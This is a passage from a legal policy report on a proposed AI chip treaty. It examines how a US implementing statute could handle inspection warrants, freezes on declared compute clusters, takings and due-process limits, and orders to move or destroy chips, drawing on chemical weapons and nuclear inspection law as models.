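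The second cap counts inspections that owners agreed to. After 20 inspections in a calendar year, the next owner could refuse, and the government could not get a routine warrant until January. A chip statute should not copy this cap. If 2,000 American sites held covered clusters, inspecting each of them once would take a century at 20 a year.

Section 306 makes it an offense to willfully refuse an authorized inspection. Read literally, this could conflict with an owner's right to withhold consent, but under *Camara* the government cannot punish an owner merely for insisting on a warrant. A chip statute should state that refusal is an offense only after an official presents a warrant or another lawful ground for entry.

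### Challenge inspections

The chemical convention also lets one member country demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another country if it suspects a violation there. If the owner of an American site refuses the inspection, section 305 requires the government to get a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The government must give the judge whatever evidence the other country has supplied, along with any other evidence of a violation.

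The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* traces this rule to a compromise by Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms and notes that it was not among the convention's original inspection provisions. Opponents of ratification had warned of a conflict with the Constitution. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens’ Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) quoted former federal judge Robert Bork's objection that a foreign state could demand an inspection "without the grounds that are essential for a search warrant".

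The convention leaves some room for American law. Its verification annex gives the inspected country up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into the site. It also requires the greatest possible access while "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on searches and property. But if a judge finds no probable cause, more time does not help. The United States would then have to offer the inspectors another way to resolve the concern, and the requesting country might not accept it. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so neither side's prediction has been tested in practice.

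The problem could arise sooner under a chip treaty. Suppose China reports that a warehouse in Ohio holds 5,000 undeclared chips but will not identify its source. If American officials had no evidence of their own, a magistrate might find the report too weak to support a criminal warrant. The owner could then keep the inspectors out, and China could accuse the United States of hiding a violation. If the report was true, the owner could move the chips during the delay.

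Negotiators could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for access that leaves time to get a warrant, and by requiring a country that asks for an inspection to submit usable evidence. Scher and colleagues expect that such details might go into separate agreements, as they did for nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The President's power to refuse

Section 307 of the 1998 Act lets the President refuse inspections on national security grounds. This power covers routine and challenge inspections, at both private and government sites. The section does not require the President to give reasons or offer the inspectors an alternative.

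Before the Act passed, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that this power directly contradicted the American promise to accept challenge inspections. Defenders can reply that section 307 opens by requiring any refusal to be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons. The power also breaches the convention only if a President uses it to refuse access that the convention requires. But other countries cannot know in advance when a President will do so, and they may claim the same right, as Biden predicted. Since nobody has tried a challenge inspection, it is hard to tell whether section 307 has weakened the convention in practice.

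A similar clause would matter from the start in a chip treaty, because the military and intelligence agencies use AI chips. If the treaty contains an exception, the statute should limit the President to that exception. The statute could also require the President to offer a substitute, such as letting inspectors measure a building's power use from outside.

The 1998 Act also lists factors for the President to consider when objecting to an individual inspector, including any risk to the country's "economic well-being", and no court may review the objection. This more modest protection could keep a suspected spy out of a data center without canceling the inspection.

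### The 2006 nuclear act

The act that implements the nuclear Additional Protocol, also in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, is a better model for chip warrants. It keeps the owner's right to refuse and the ex parte hearing but drops the caps and the separate criminal warrant. The official can justify the choice of a site with specific evidence that gives probable cause to believe that required information is wrong or incomplete and that the site holds evidence of this. The official can instead show that the choice follows a reasonable general plan based on neutral criteria.

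A chip statute could use the same two grounds for challenge inspections. The Ohio warehouse would still be a difficult case, since an anonymous report may not count as specific evidence. But officials could support the report with sales records or electricity bills, and they would only have to show that a declaration was missing. Owners would probably argue that a foreign accusation requires a criminal warrant, especially if an inspection could lead to prison. The Supreme Court has not decided that question.

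The nuclear act also lets officials enter without consent or a warrant when the protocol calls for access within two hours or less, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". This wording avoids a direct conflict with the Constitution but leaves officials to guess what a court would allow. In a chip law, such a provision would be most useful at licensed facilities, where inspectors already in one hall might ask to see the next. The same chapter of the U.S. Code includes a severability clause in case a court strikes down this power.

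### When a cloud company refuses

Suppose a cloud company runs a hall with 2,000 H100s. It owns 1,600 and rents them to customers over the internet. The other 400 belong to a drug company, which keeps them in a locked cage. Commerce randomly selects the hall for inspection, and the cloud company refuses entry because its contracts promise customers secrecy.

A Commerce official would take an affidavit to a magistrate, who could approve the warrant the same day. If officials reasonably suspect that someone will move the chips in the meantime, they can argue for posting a guard at the doors. *Patel* allows police to guard hotel records until a hearing, although disrupting a working data center is a greater burden. The company's contracts would not block the warrant, but the statute should protect the company from customer lawsuits for obeying it.

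The affidavit needs to list the locked cage separately. In *Camara*, the building's manager had let the inspectors in, but the city did not claim that the manager's permission covered the tenant's rooms. The cloud company's consent would probably not cover the drug company's cage either. Section 305 calls for the consent of the owner "or" the operator, occupant or agent in charge, so officials might ask whoever is most likely to agree. A chip statute should require officials to notify whoever controls each locked space and get their consent.

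The remaining problem is the customers' data on the 1,600 rented chips. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and trace cables without opening any files. But they would also need job records showing how many chips worked together and for how long, because a yearly hardware count would not detect a forbidden training run. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,600 H100s could reach the forbidden level in about a week.

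Both the chemical and nuclear acts bar inspectors from seeing research data unless the treaty requires access. A company could call its job records research data, so a chip statute should explicitly let inspectors see them. The first warrant should not cover customers' files, training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), prices or personnel records. If the job records suggest a forbidden training run, officials could apply for a second warrant that names the customer and the files they need. A company whose trade secrets leaked could claim compensation.

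The affidavit for a routine chip inspection could adapt section 305's eight points and add one on customers' data:

| Section 305 | Chip version |
|---|---|
| The convention is in force | The treaty is in force for the United States |
| The site must report and is open to routine inspection | The site must appear in a declaration, even if nobody has filed one |
| The purpose is to check reported chemicals and activities | The purpose is to check the chips, their connections and their use |
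| Items, documents and areas to search | Halls, cages, racks and types of record to inspect |
| The visit fits within the annual caps | The number of visits to the site this year, with no national cap |
| The OPCW followed its selection procedures | The written plan selected the site, or specific evidence suggests a false or missing declaration |
| Earliest start and latest finish | The same |
| The visit stays within the convention's time limits | The visit stays within the treaty's time limits, unless the owner agrees to more |
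| No equivalent | How inspectors will avoid seeing customers' files |

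## Freezing declared chips before they are removed

A declaration records where chips were on the day the owner filed it. If owners must declare by day 30 and the government has until day 120 to collect the chips or start monitoring them, an owner could have 90 days in between. A lab with three eight-chip servers could use that time to sell one server abroad and no longer meet the definition of a covered cluster.

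A standstill order would ban owners from using, moving or selling declared chips until the government collects them or places them under monitoring. The owner would keep title and possession and need not have done anything wrong. In a seizure, by contrast, the government takes possession, and in a forfeiture it takes title, usually because of an offense. Unlike a sanctions freeze, which blocks a person's assets because of who that person is and often lasts for years, a standstill order would apply to chips because of their computing power and would end within months.

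### Selling, moving and using

A ban on transfers stops sales, leases and new loans secured on the chips, but the owner can still run them and earn money from them. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that dealers already owned, partly because the dealers could still keep, transport or give away the feathers. Chip owners would have fewer rights left if the statute also banned moving the chips.

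A ban on movement is a small burden for most owners, because they rarely move their servers. It would hurt a company whose lease on a building is about to end, or one that must send a failed part away for repair. It would also prevent moves that the United States had not reported to the treaty body 14 days in advance.

A ban on use is much more expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, a lab with 24 chips would lose about $138,000 in 120 days. A cloud company could also lose customers permanently.

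Whether a ban on use is justified depends on what the owner could do with the chips before they are removed. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 24 H100s would need about 16 months to reach the draft agreement's main limit of 10^24 operations. But the draft also sets a limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that existed before the treaty, which the same chips could reach in about 49 days.

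Congress could ban only training and let owners keep running existing models. Officials could check job records afterward, which is probably good enough for a small lab. Relying on later checks is riskier for a large data center, which could finish a forbidden run before anyone looked. Roughly 100 H100s could reach the main training limit within 120 days, so Commerce should be able to stop all use of clusters above that size if their owners refuse early monitoring.

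### Freezing by statute or by order

Congress could write the freeze into the statute, so that it starts for every covered cluster on the day the treaty enters into force. It could instead have Commerce send each owner an order, but that would give owners much more to challenge in court: the chip count, the reasons, the procedure and the authority of the official who signed the order. If 2,000 sites held covered clusters, Commerce would have to justify 2,000 orders. Owners who heard about the first orders could sell their chips before their own arrived.

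An automatic freeze involves no agency decision for a court to review. Owners could still argue that the statute is unconstitutional or does not cover their chips, but they would have a weak claim to individual hearings before the freeze. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without first hearing each owner, because the increase applied to everyone.

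The freeze should start on a fixed date, whether or not the owner has declared, because owners could otherwise gain time by declaring late. As with declarations, penalties should apply only to people who knew about the duty or whom Commerce had notified. If Congress passes the statute before ratification, owners will know about the freeze in advance and could sell their chips before it starts. Congress could require them to report every sale from the day of enactment, so that Commerce can trace the chips to their buyers.

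Individual orders are still better for stopping all use, because the risk and cost vary between data centers.

### Would a freeze be a taking?

The government's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their workers would move to copper and other mines needed for the war. The mines had seven days to stop using materials in development work and 60 days to stop all operations except basic maintenance. Small mines were exempt, and others could apply for exceptions. The Board later required owners to list their equipment and get permission before disposing of some of it. The order lasted until June 1945. The Court held that the order was not a taking, so the owners received no compensation.

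A standstill order would likewise ban use and sales and require an inventory, while leaving the property in the owner's hands. That matters because in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court required compensation after the government took possession and control of a coal mine during the war. Under a chip freeze, the owner should therefore keep the keys to the server room. If federal technicians ran the servers or guards decided who could enter, the owner could argue that the government had taken possession.

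The argument that the Board had the power to issue the gold-mine order was weaker. In the Court of Claims, where the case was called *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, even a judge who would have ruled for the government disregarded the paragraph closing the mines and relied on the order's other, valid parts. Congress can avoid that problem by writing the freeze into the statute.

The war also helped the government. The law review article *Economic Liberty Takings* attributes the ruling partly to wartime needs and argues that businesses closed during the COVID-19 pandemic deserved compensation. Courts disagree about how emergencies in general affect takings claims, according to the Daily Journal's *There is no COVID exception to the takings clause* (2025). Congress could explain in the statute why uncontrolled chips are dangerous, but a court might not treat that danger like a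 war.

The U.S. Supreme Court set a peacetime precedent in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had halted nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that the government had taken the whole value of their land for those months. The Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property and held, 6–3, that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking. Judges must weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

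Some of the Court's reasons apply directly to chips. The Court wrote that if governments had to pay for every pause, they might abandon pauses, and owners would rush to build before the new rules arrived. Chip owners would likewise rush to sell. The Court also thought a general ban was less likely to single out individual owners, which is another reason to freeze all covered clusters by statute.

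The ruling has limits a drafter should respect. The Court said that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", and it did not decide whether a series of short bans could add up to a taking. It also said that some landowners might have won if they had challenged the ban's effect on their own lots. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, counted almost six years without building because he included the court order and new plan that followed the 32-month ban. A chip owner could likewise count the freeze together with any restrictions that followed it.

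### Why aging chips might be different

The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* reasoned that land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted". Chip owners could reply that their property won't. A house can still be built on an empty lot after a three-year delay, but a chip has to compete with faster models every year, so a freeze would leave it idle when it could earn the most.

Suppose a lab owns 24 H100s worth $750,000. Assume their value falls by a fixed percentage each year, whether or not they run, and reflects the income they can still earn. The lab recovers the lost value as income, but only if the chips run.

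| Length of freeze | Loss if value falls 30% a year | Loss if value falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | $83,000 (11%) | $153,000 (20%) |
| One year | $225,000 (30%) | $375,000 (50%) |
| 32 months | $460,000 (61%) | $632,000 (84%) |

The losses over 120 days are probably too small to support a claim. A California appeals court that compared COVID-19 closures to the gold-mine order looked for a loss of 85 percent or more, according to the legal blog California Eminent Domain Report. At the faster rate of decline, a freeze as long as the Tahoe moratorium would cause a loss within a percentage point of that figure.

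The government could answer that the treaty's limits on AI would reduce demand for the chips even without a freeze. It could also cite *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Supreme Court wrote that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. But that passage was mainly about goods that owners can profit from only by selling them, and chip owners can earn money by running their chips.

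Siegel's *The impact of Tahoe-Sierra on temporary regulatory takings law* explains that the effects of *Tahoe-Sierra* have spread well beyond building bans to other temporary restrictions. It is still hard to predict how a court would apply the ruling to property with a useful life of perhaps five years. A 120-day freeze would probably survive, but one that stopped all use for more than a year would be much riskier. Congress could also pay for lost use even where the Constitution does not require it.

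### When the hearing can come afterward

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. If Commerce gave a chip owner two weeks' notice, the owner could move the chips out of the building before the hearing.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) provides the usual test for whether a hearing can wait. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical records, without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed this after weighing three things:

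1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help.
3. What the government needs, including the cost of those safeguards.

All three considerations favor banning sales and movement before holding a hearing. The owner keeps the chips and can still earn money from them. Mistakes should be fairly rare, because the main question is how many chips of each model the owner has. A prior hearing would defeat the purpose of the freeze.

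A ban on all use is harder to justify without a prior hearing, especially for a large data center. The Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without warning in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), partly because the owner could have sailed it away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it generally required a hearing before the government seized real estate, which cannot be moved or hidden. A hall with 50,000 chips is more like real estate in this respect. Once the ban on movement is in force, Commerce could usually give the operator a few days to respond before ordering a shutdown, unless it had evidence that a forbidden training run was under way.

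A later hearing must also come soon enough to be useful. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a law that could make a suspended bank official wait about 90 days for a decision. A wait that long would take up three quarters of a 120-day freeze on an owner's chips.

### Temporary denial orders as a model

The Commerce Department already uses temporary denial orders to quickly bar people and companies from taking part in exports that American rules control. According to eCFR's *Temporary denials*, the online text of the regulation, an assistant secretary can issue an order without a hearing if it is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation". A violation counts as imminent if it is either about to happen or likely. The order must describe the expected violation and explain why there was no hearing.

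An order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can ask to renew it for up to 180 days, and the target can oppose the renewal and get a hearing. In 2023 BIS began allowing renewals of up to a year when there is a pattern of repeated or continuing apparent violations. The target can also appeal at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An administrative law judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the head of BIS then has five to decide.

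These deadlines would suit a chip freeze, but the legal test for a denial order would not. That test requires evidence about the target's conduct, and most chip owners will have done nothing suspicious. For them, the test should be whether the chips are part of a covered cluster.

Temporary denial orders can also be renewed for many years. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security again renewed its order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, in a case that began in March 2008. The regulation doesn't limit the number of renewals. A chip statute should set a limit, because *Tahoe-Sierra* left open how to treat repeated bans.

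Even the short appeal deadlines can be missed. The Federal Register's *In the Matter of* (2026) records an appeal by a Belgian businessman, Hans De Geetere, that reached the judges' office on February 12, 2026. The judges belong to the Coast Guard, whose parent department had lost its funding, so nobody took up the case until May 6. The recommended decision came on May 14, three months after the appeal arrived. The delay did no harm, because the order had expired in 2023 and the judge dismissed the appeal as moot. For the owner of frozen chips, the same delay would use up most of the 120 days.

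### Terms for the statute

The freeze could work as follows:

1. From the day the treaty enters into force for the United States, nobody may sell, lease, pledge, export or move a chip in a covered cluster without a permit from Commerce. Nobody may use one for training that the treaty forbids.
2. Commerce may order an owner to stop all use of a cluster above 100 H100-equivalents if the owner refuses early monitoring, or of any covered cluster if there is specific evidence of forbidden training.
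3. The freeze ends when the government collects the chips or starts monitoring them, and after 120 days at the latest. Commerce may extend it for a particular owner by up to 60 days at a time, with written reasons, to a total of 300 days.
4. Hospitals, emergency services and operators of power, water and communications networks may keep using the chips that their essential services need.
5. Owners may install security updates, make repairs and run cooling equipment. They may move chips to escape a fire or flood if they tell Commerce within 24 hours.
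6. An owner may apply for release at any time. Commerce must decide within five working days, and an independent reviewer must decide any appeal within 10 more.

The exception for critical services should depend on what the chips are used for rather than who owns them, because many hospitals rent computing power. A cloud company could then keep a hospital's scan-reading software running during a shutdown order. To stop the company from claiming that a whole data hall serves one hospital, the statute could cap the exception at the average number of chips the service used over the previous 90 days. The ban on selling and moving would still apply to those chips.

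Security updates need an explicit exception because a ban on "use" might otherwise prevent an owner from turning on a server to install them. But new firmware could change the serial numbers or job records that inspectors read, so owners should have to log each update and keep a copy of the earlier records. An owner who replaces a broken chip should also have to keep the old one on site, since it still counts as working under Article V.

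If Commerce or the reviewer misses a deadline, the statute should lift any order to stop all use of the chips but keep the ban on selling them, moving them or using them for forbidden training. If a missed deadline released the chips completely, another funding lapse could free thousands of them at once.

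## Orders to move or destroy chips, and environmental lawsuits

Once the freeze is holding the chips in place, the government needs authority to move or destroy them. The closest American model for a destruction order is a 1985 law that told the Defense Department to destroy the country's chemical weapons by September 30, 1994. The department finished on July 7, 2023, almost 29 years late. It already owned the weapons, so the delay was not caused by owners fighting to keep their property.

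### What the order must specify

The 1985 law, now section 1521 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions*), deals with most of the questions that a chip statute would face. The requirement for a written record comes from an older version of the section, in the 1994 Code.

| Question | Chemical weapons | A chip statute |
|---|---|---|
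| Which items? | The stockpile that existed on November 8, 1985 | Registered chips, by serial number, plus any that officials find later |
| Whose duty? | The Secretary of Defense | The owner hands over the chips, and Energy moves or destroys them on Commerce's written order |
| What counts as destruction? | Demolishing the weapons by any means, or making them useless and harmless | Breaking every processor so that nobody can repair or reuse it |
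| By when? | A fixed date, which Congress kept changing | A set number of days after each order, with a final date for the whole program |
| What proof? | A permanent written record | A signed list of serial numbers, which would also support the treaty's destruction certificate |
| What if the treaty ends? | The duty continues, because Congress imposed it before the treaty existed | Destruction stops, and the chips stay in custody for a limited time |

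An order to move chips also needs a destination and a pickup date that leaves time for the treaty's 14-day notice. It should make the government responsible for any damage after pickup.

The 1985 law defines destruction by its result and mentions incineration only as one possible method. That let the Army use other methods later, but it also allowed decades of argument about which method was best. A chip statute should also define destruction by its result, but it should approve shredding by name so that officials can start without studying the alternatives.

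Two details of the 1994 version would be dangerous to copy. First, it let the Secretary delay destroying up to 10 percent of the stockpile in a war or national emergency. Using this power would breach a chip treaty that had no such exception. Second, it replaced its own deadline with the treaty's once the United States ratified the treaty, which gave the Army more than two extra years in 1997. The current version sets the treaty's deadline "but not later than December 31, 2023", and a chip statute should likewise apply whichever date comes first.

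The end of the treaty is the hardest case. A President could probably withdraw without asking Congress. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan. But the implementing statute would remain in force until Congress repealed it, so officials might have to keep destroying chips after the treaty had ended. If the duty to destroy chips instead ended as soon as the treaty did, owners would have a reason to delay whenever the treaty seemed likely to end.

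A compromise would stop destruction at once but keep the chips in custody for up to 180 days, then return them unless Congress decided otherwise. Owners who had already received compensation would have to repay it to get their chips back. The compromise only helps owners whose chips still exist, which is a reason to collect chips first and destroy them later. But a government holding a warehouse full of working chips could quickly put them back into use if it abandoned the treaty.

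### From $1.7 billion to more than $25 billion

Government auditors at GAO followed the chemical weapons program from its early years, and the estimates below come from four of their reports: *Chemical Weapons* (1991), *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1993), *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) and *Chemical Weapons* (2003).

| Year of change | New deadline | Cost estimate around that time |
|---|---|---|
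| 1985 | September 30, 1994 | $1.7 billion |
| 1988 | April 30, 1997 | $3.1 billion |
| 1991 | July 31, 1999 | $6.5 billion |
| 1992 | December 31, 2004 | Nearly $8 billion |
| 1997 | April 29, 2007, under the treaty | $12.4 billion |
| 2006 | April 29, 2012, under a treaty extension | At least $25.2 billion, estimated in 2003 |

A 2011 amendment set a final deadline of December 31, 2017, for destroying the US chemical weapons stockpile, and a 2015 amendment moved it to the end of 2023. The Army finished burning weapons at its last incinerator in January 2012. The remaining tenth of the stockpile, at Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, Kentucky, took 11 more years to destroy.

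Several of the deadlines were based on optimistic guesses. In 1991 the Army planned to destroy 24 rockets an hour, although its first plant, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, averaged only 13 in its best month. Missing a deadline had few consequences, since the law only required the Secretary to notify Congress. According to GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007), the program was working toward March 2017, although the treaty deadline was then 2012.

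### What delayed the program

State permits were a major cause of delay. The Army considered it too dangerous to move the weapons to one or two central sites, so it needed permits in eight states, and federal law lets each state set stricter waste rules than the national ones. Utah took 17 months longer to approve its plant than the Army had predicted in 1992. Between February and August 1996, the expected permit dates at four other sites slipped by another four to 10 months. Kentucky wanted proof that no alternative to the Army's method existed or could be developed, which is close to impossible to provide.

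The choice of technology mattered most at Pueblo and Blue Grass, the two sites that finished last. In 1996 Congress barred construction spending at both sites until the Defense Department had studied alternatives to incineration and another 180 days had passed. The department did not choose a method for Blue Grass until February 2003.

Local opposition is harder to separate from the other causes, because opponents worked through state regulators and Congress. In Anniston, Alabama, officials and residents worried about emergency plans for schools and people with special needs. The Defense Department took $40.5 million from other parts of the program to buy protective equipment for the area. This left Pine Bluff, Arkansas, short of money and helped delay it by a year, at an eventual cost of $90 million.

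Equipment failures and accidents also stopped work. The plant on Johnston Atoll had trouble with conveyor belts and sliding gates, then closed for six months while engineers investigated possible construction defects. Congress had forbidden the mainland plants to begin testing until Johnston Atoll passed its own tests, so a breakdown there could delay them all. In July 2002 a worker at the plant in Tooele, Utah, came into contact with nerve agent during maintenance, and the plant stopped destroying weapons for about eight months.

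GAO estimated the cost of delays at five incineration sites between 2001 and March 2003. It attributed $116 million to funding problems, $75 million to the Tooele accident and $65 million to permits, and listed no cost for court orders.

### The lawsuits

Opponents often relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. For the most serious effects, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement. NEPA does not require the agency to choose the cleanest option.

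In *Greenpeace USA v. Stone* (1990), Greenpeace tried to stop the Army from shipping about 100,000 nerve-agent shells from West Germany to Johnston Atoll, arguing that the Army should have studied the whole journey in a single environmental impact statement. A federal judge in Hawaii refused to issue an injunction. He held that NEPA did not apply to the trip across Germany, partly because the two governments had agreed on it and a ruling could interfere with foreign policy. The shells arrived that November, and an appeals court later dismissed the case as moot. A chip treaty would give the government a similar argument about shipments from abroad, but not about new construction in the United States.

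The Chemical Weapons Working Group, a coalition opposed to incineration, sued over the Tooele plant on May 10, 1996. *Chemical Weapons Working Gp. v. US Dept. of Army* (1997), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, recounts that the judge refused an injunction on August 13 after a nine-day hearing, and that the Army began destroying nerve agent nine days later. The group sought an injunction again in January 1997, with evidence of small leaks inside the plant, cracks in the floors and jammed rocket parts. By early February, the plant had destroyed 11,472 rockets. The judge held six more days of hearings and refused again on March 24.

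On April 22, 1997, the federal appeals court in Denver upheld the first refusal. According to a legal journal's summary, ELR's *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. Department of the Army* (1997), the judges accepted that a possible accident in storage was a greater risk than incineration. They also held that the group could not use a lawsuit under federal waste law to attack Utah's permit indirectly, and that the 1985 law gave private groups no right to enforce its promise of "maximum protection". A chip statute should state whether outside groups can sue to enforce it, so that courts do not have to decide.

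The coalition brought a broader case in 2003 over four incinerators. On August 4 it asked a judge in Washington to keep the Anniston plant from starting. He refused on August 8, and the plant started the next day. The lawsuit continued for six more years, partly because the two sides were trying to settle. In *Chemical Weapons Working Group v. United States Department of Defense* (2009), the court ruled for the Army without a trial. It held that the Army had reasonably considered newer technology and did not need to write a new impact statement whenever new information appeared.

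Opponents in Oregon sued the state's environmental agency on October 31, 2008, over a trial burn of mustard agent that contained mercury. A state judge ruled against them a year later, after three days of hearings. Mahall (2009), in *Oregon Judge Rules for Army in Incineration Lawsuit*, called this the sixth lawsuit over the Umatilla plant and wrote that the Army had lost none of them. This is the Army's own account, but the federal cases had similar outcomes.

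### Did permits cause more delay than injunctions?

The record supports this hypothesis. Permits delayed several plants for months or years, while judges in Hawaii, Utah and Washington refused every injunction described above. But permits were not necessarily the largest cause of delay. In the 2003 audit, funding problems and the Tooele accident each caused more delay than permits did, and the dispute over technology probably delayed the last two sites more than permits did.

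Lawsuits can also cause delay without an injunction. In 2007 the Army paused shipments of treated nerve-agent waste from Indiana to Texas while a federal judge considered a request to stop them. The judge refused the request. Agencies may spend longer on environmental studies because they expect to defend them in court. The Army took five months to go from a draft impact statement to a final decision at Tooele in 1989, but 26 months at Pine Bluff in the 1990s. The records do not show how much of the difference came from fear of litigation.

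The government would have a harder time arguing in a chip case that delay is dangerous, which is one of its best arguments. Old rockets can leak or explode, so the judge in Utah could conclude that waiting was more dangerous than burning them. If the freeze works, keeping chips in a locked warehouse for a few more months creates little physical danger, so the government would have to rely on the treaty deadline and the risk that owners will break the freeze.

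### Chips are easier to shred than to house

Destroying chips should not require a technology as disputed as incineration. The H100's main processor is about eight square centimeters of silicon, and an industrial shredder can ruin it in seconds. If each chip weighs two kilograms with its circuit board and heat sink, a data center's 100,000 chips would weigh 200 metric tons. A shredder that handles one metric ton an hour could destroy them in 25 eight-hour days.

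The shredded boards contain metals that can pollute soil and water, but recyclers already handle this kind of waste. Federal hazardous-waste rules exempt shredded circuit boards sent for recycling if the operator removes certain batteries and mercury parts and keeps the pieces in suitable containers. States can set stricter rules. Because moving chips is much safer than moving nerve agent, the government could send them to a few existing recycling plants and need fewer permits.

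Keeping chips running is much harder. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. If the government moved 50,000 chips from small sites into new monitored facilities, their servers could need more than 60 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average use of 50,000 American homes. A new site of this size would need land, a grid connection and probably an air permit for its backup generators, so building it within 120 days is unrealistic.

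The government could avoid most of this work by renting space in existing data centers. Chips that don't fit could go to an ordinary warehouse and stay switched off, which requires guards but little electricity. But their owners would lose the income from running them and might demand more compensation.

### Environmental review after *Seven County*

NEPA would rarely apply to a private company that moves its own servers into its own building. It could apply if a federal agency built a storage site, paid for one or ordered the move. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made NEPA lawsuits harder to win.

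The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The federal railway board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court rejected it because the board had not fully studied the additional drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent, though three justices gave narrower reasons. The majority held that courts must give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail, and that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as oil wells and distant refineries. It also held that a flawed statement does not automatically justify blocking a project.

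After *Seven County*, opponents of a chip facility would struggle to argue that Commerce should have studied the factories that might make replacement chips. They could still sue if Commerce ignored the facility's own noise or water use, or if it did no study where NEPA required one. The ruling also doesn't change state permit requirements.

The wording of the chip statute could affect whether the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to removal orders. In *Flint Ridge Development Co. v. Scenic Rivers Association* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a housing agency did not have to write an environmental impact statement when another law gave it only 30 days to act. Congress added a similar exception to NEPA in 2023, along with one for actions over which an agency has no discretion. If the statute required the Commerce Department to order the removal of every chip above the threshold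 by a fixed date, the department could argue that NEPA did not apply to those orders. It would still have discretion over where to build a new facility.

### Four ways to limit reviews and permits

Congress could also limit environmental law directly. Each option leaves some possible causes of delay in place.

| Option | What it would speed up | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption from NEPA | Federal studies and lawsuits over them | State permits and other federal environmental laws |
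| Deadline for the review | Federal studies | State permits and lawsuits over a rushed study |
| Preemption of state permits | State and local approvals | Federal studies and permits |
| Border-style waiver | Nearly all approvals under federal, state and local law | Constitutional claims and disputes over money |

Congress could fully exempt the moving, storage and destruction of chips from NEPA, as it did for some subsidized semiconductor factories in 2024. The exemption would need specific wording, because the 1985 chemical weapons law began "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", yet the Army still wrote impact statements and applied for state permits. The main objection is that officials would lose a chance to find mistakes, such as a storage site in a flood zone, and neighbors might learn about a project only when construction began. An exemption makes more sense for shredding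 chips and moving them into existing buildings than for new construction.

NEPA gives agencies one year for a shorter environmental assessment and two years for a full impact statement, which is far too slow for orders to move or destroy chips. A chip statute could allow 30 days, but a rushed study might miss real problems and be easier to attack in court. The chemical weapons program also showed that officials can miss a deadline repeatedly if missing it has no consequences. The statute should therefore let the project go ahead on day 31 while the study continues, and require Commerce to fix any serious problem the study reveals.

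**Preemption.** Congress could replace state permits with a single federal one. In 1997 GAO thought that standardizing environmental rules for the chemical weapons sites could control costs, but it expected states, local governments and environmental groups to resist. Their objection would be strong for chips, since people next to a data center would lose their say over the permit but still live with the generators and noise. Congress also cannot order state officials to issue federal permits, so a federal agency would need the staff to do it.

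A milder approach would keep state permits but pay states for the work of issuing them. The chemical weapons law already lets the Defense Department fund states' costs of processing and overseeing permits. Congress could combine such payments with a rule that a federal permit takes over if a state has not decided within 45 days. The President can also exempt federal waste facilities from state rules for a year at a time when this is in the "paramount interest of the United States", but that would not help a private data center.

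**A border-style waiver.** A 2005 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement if the Secretary considers the waiver necessary to build border barriers quickly. A waiver takes effect when the government publishes it, and the law restricts most lawsuits over it to constitutional claims. Lower courts have upheld the power, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to hear challenges.

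This is the fastest option and the easiest to abuse. One official could set aside worker safety rules or drinking water protections without explaining why each waiver was needed. Chip owners might fear that the government would also waive the statute's own confidentiality rules. The power also does not prevent all lawsuits. In 2019 a federal judge in California blocked the use of military money for border barriers, and the Supreme Court let the work continue about two months later.

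A chip statute could use a narrower waiver that covers only new monitored facilities and a list of named laws. Worker safety and hazardous waste laws would still apply. Commerce would have to publish its reasons for each site, and the waiver power could expire after a year. Shredding chips and moving them into existing buildings would have a separate NEPA exemption. Other new facilities would get the 30-day review and the 45-day limit on state permits. These provisions would not make it possible to build a substation in four months, so the government should reserve space in existing data centers before it ratifies the treaty.

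## Compensation clauses and their power to prevent injunctions

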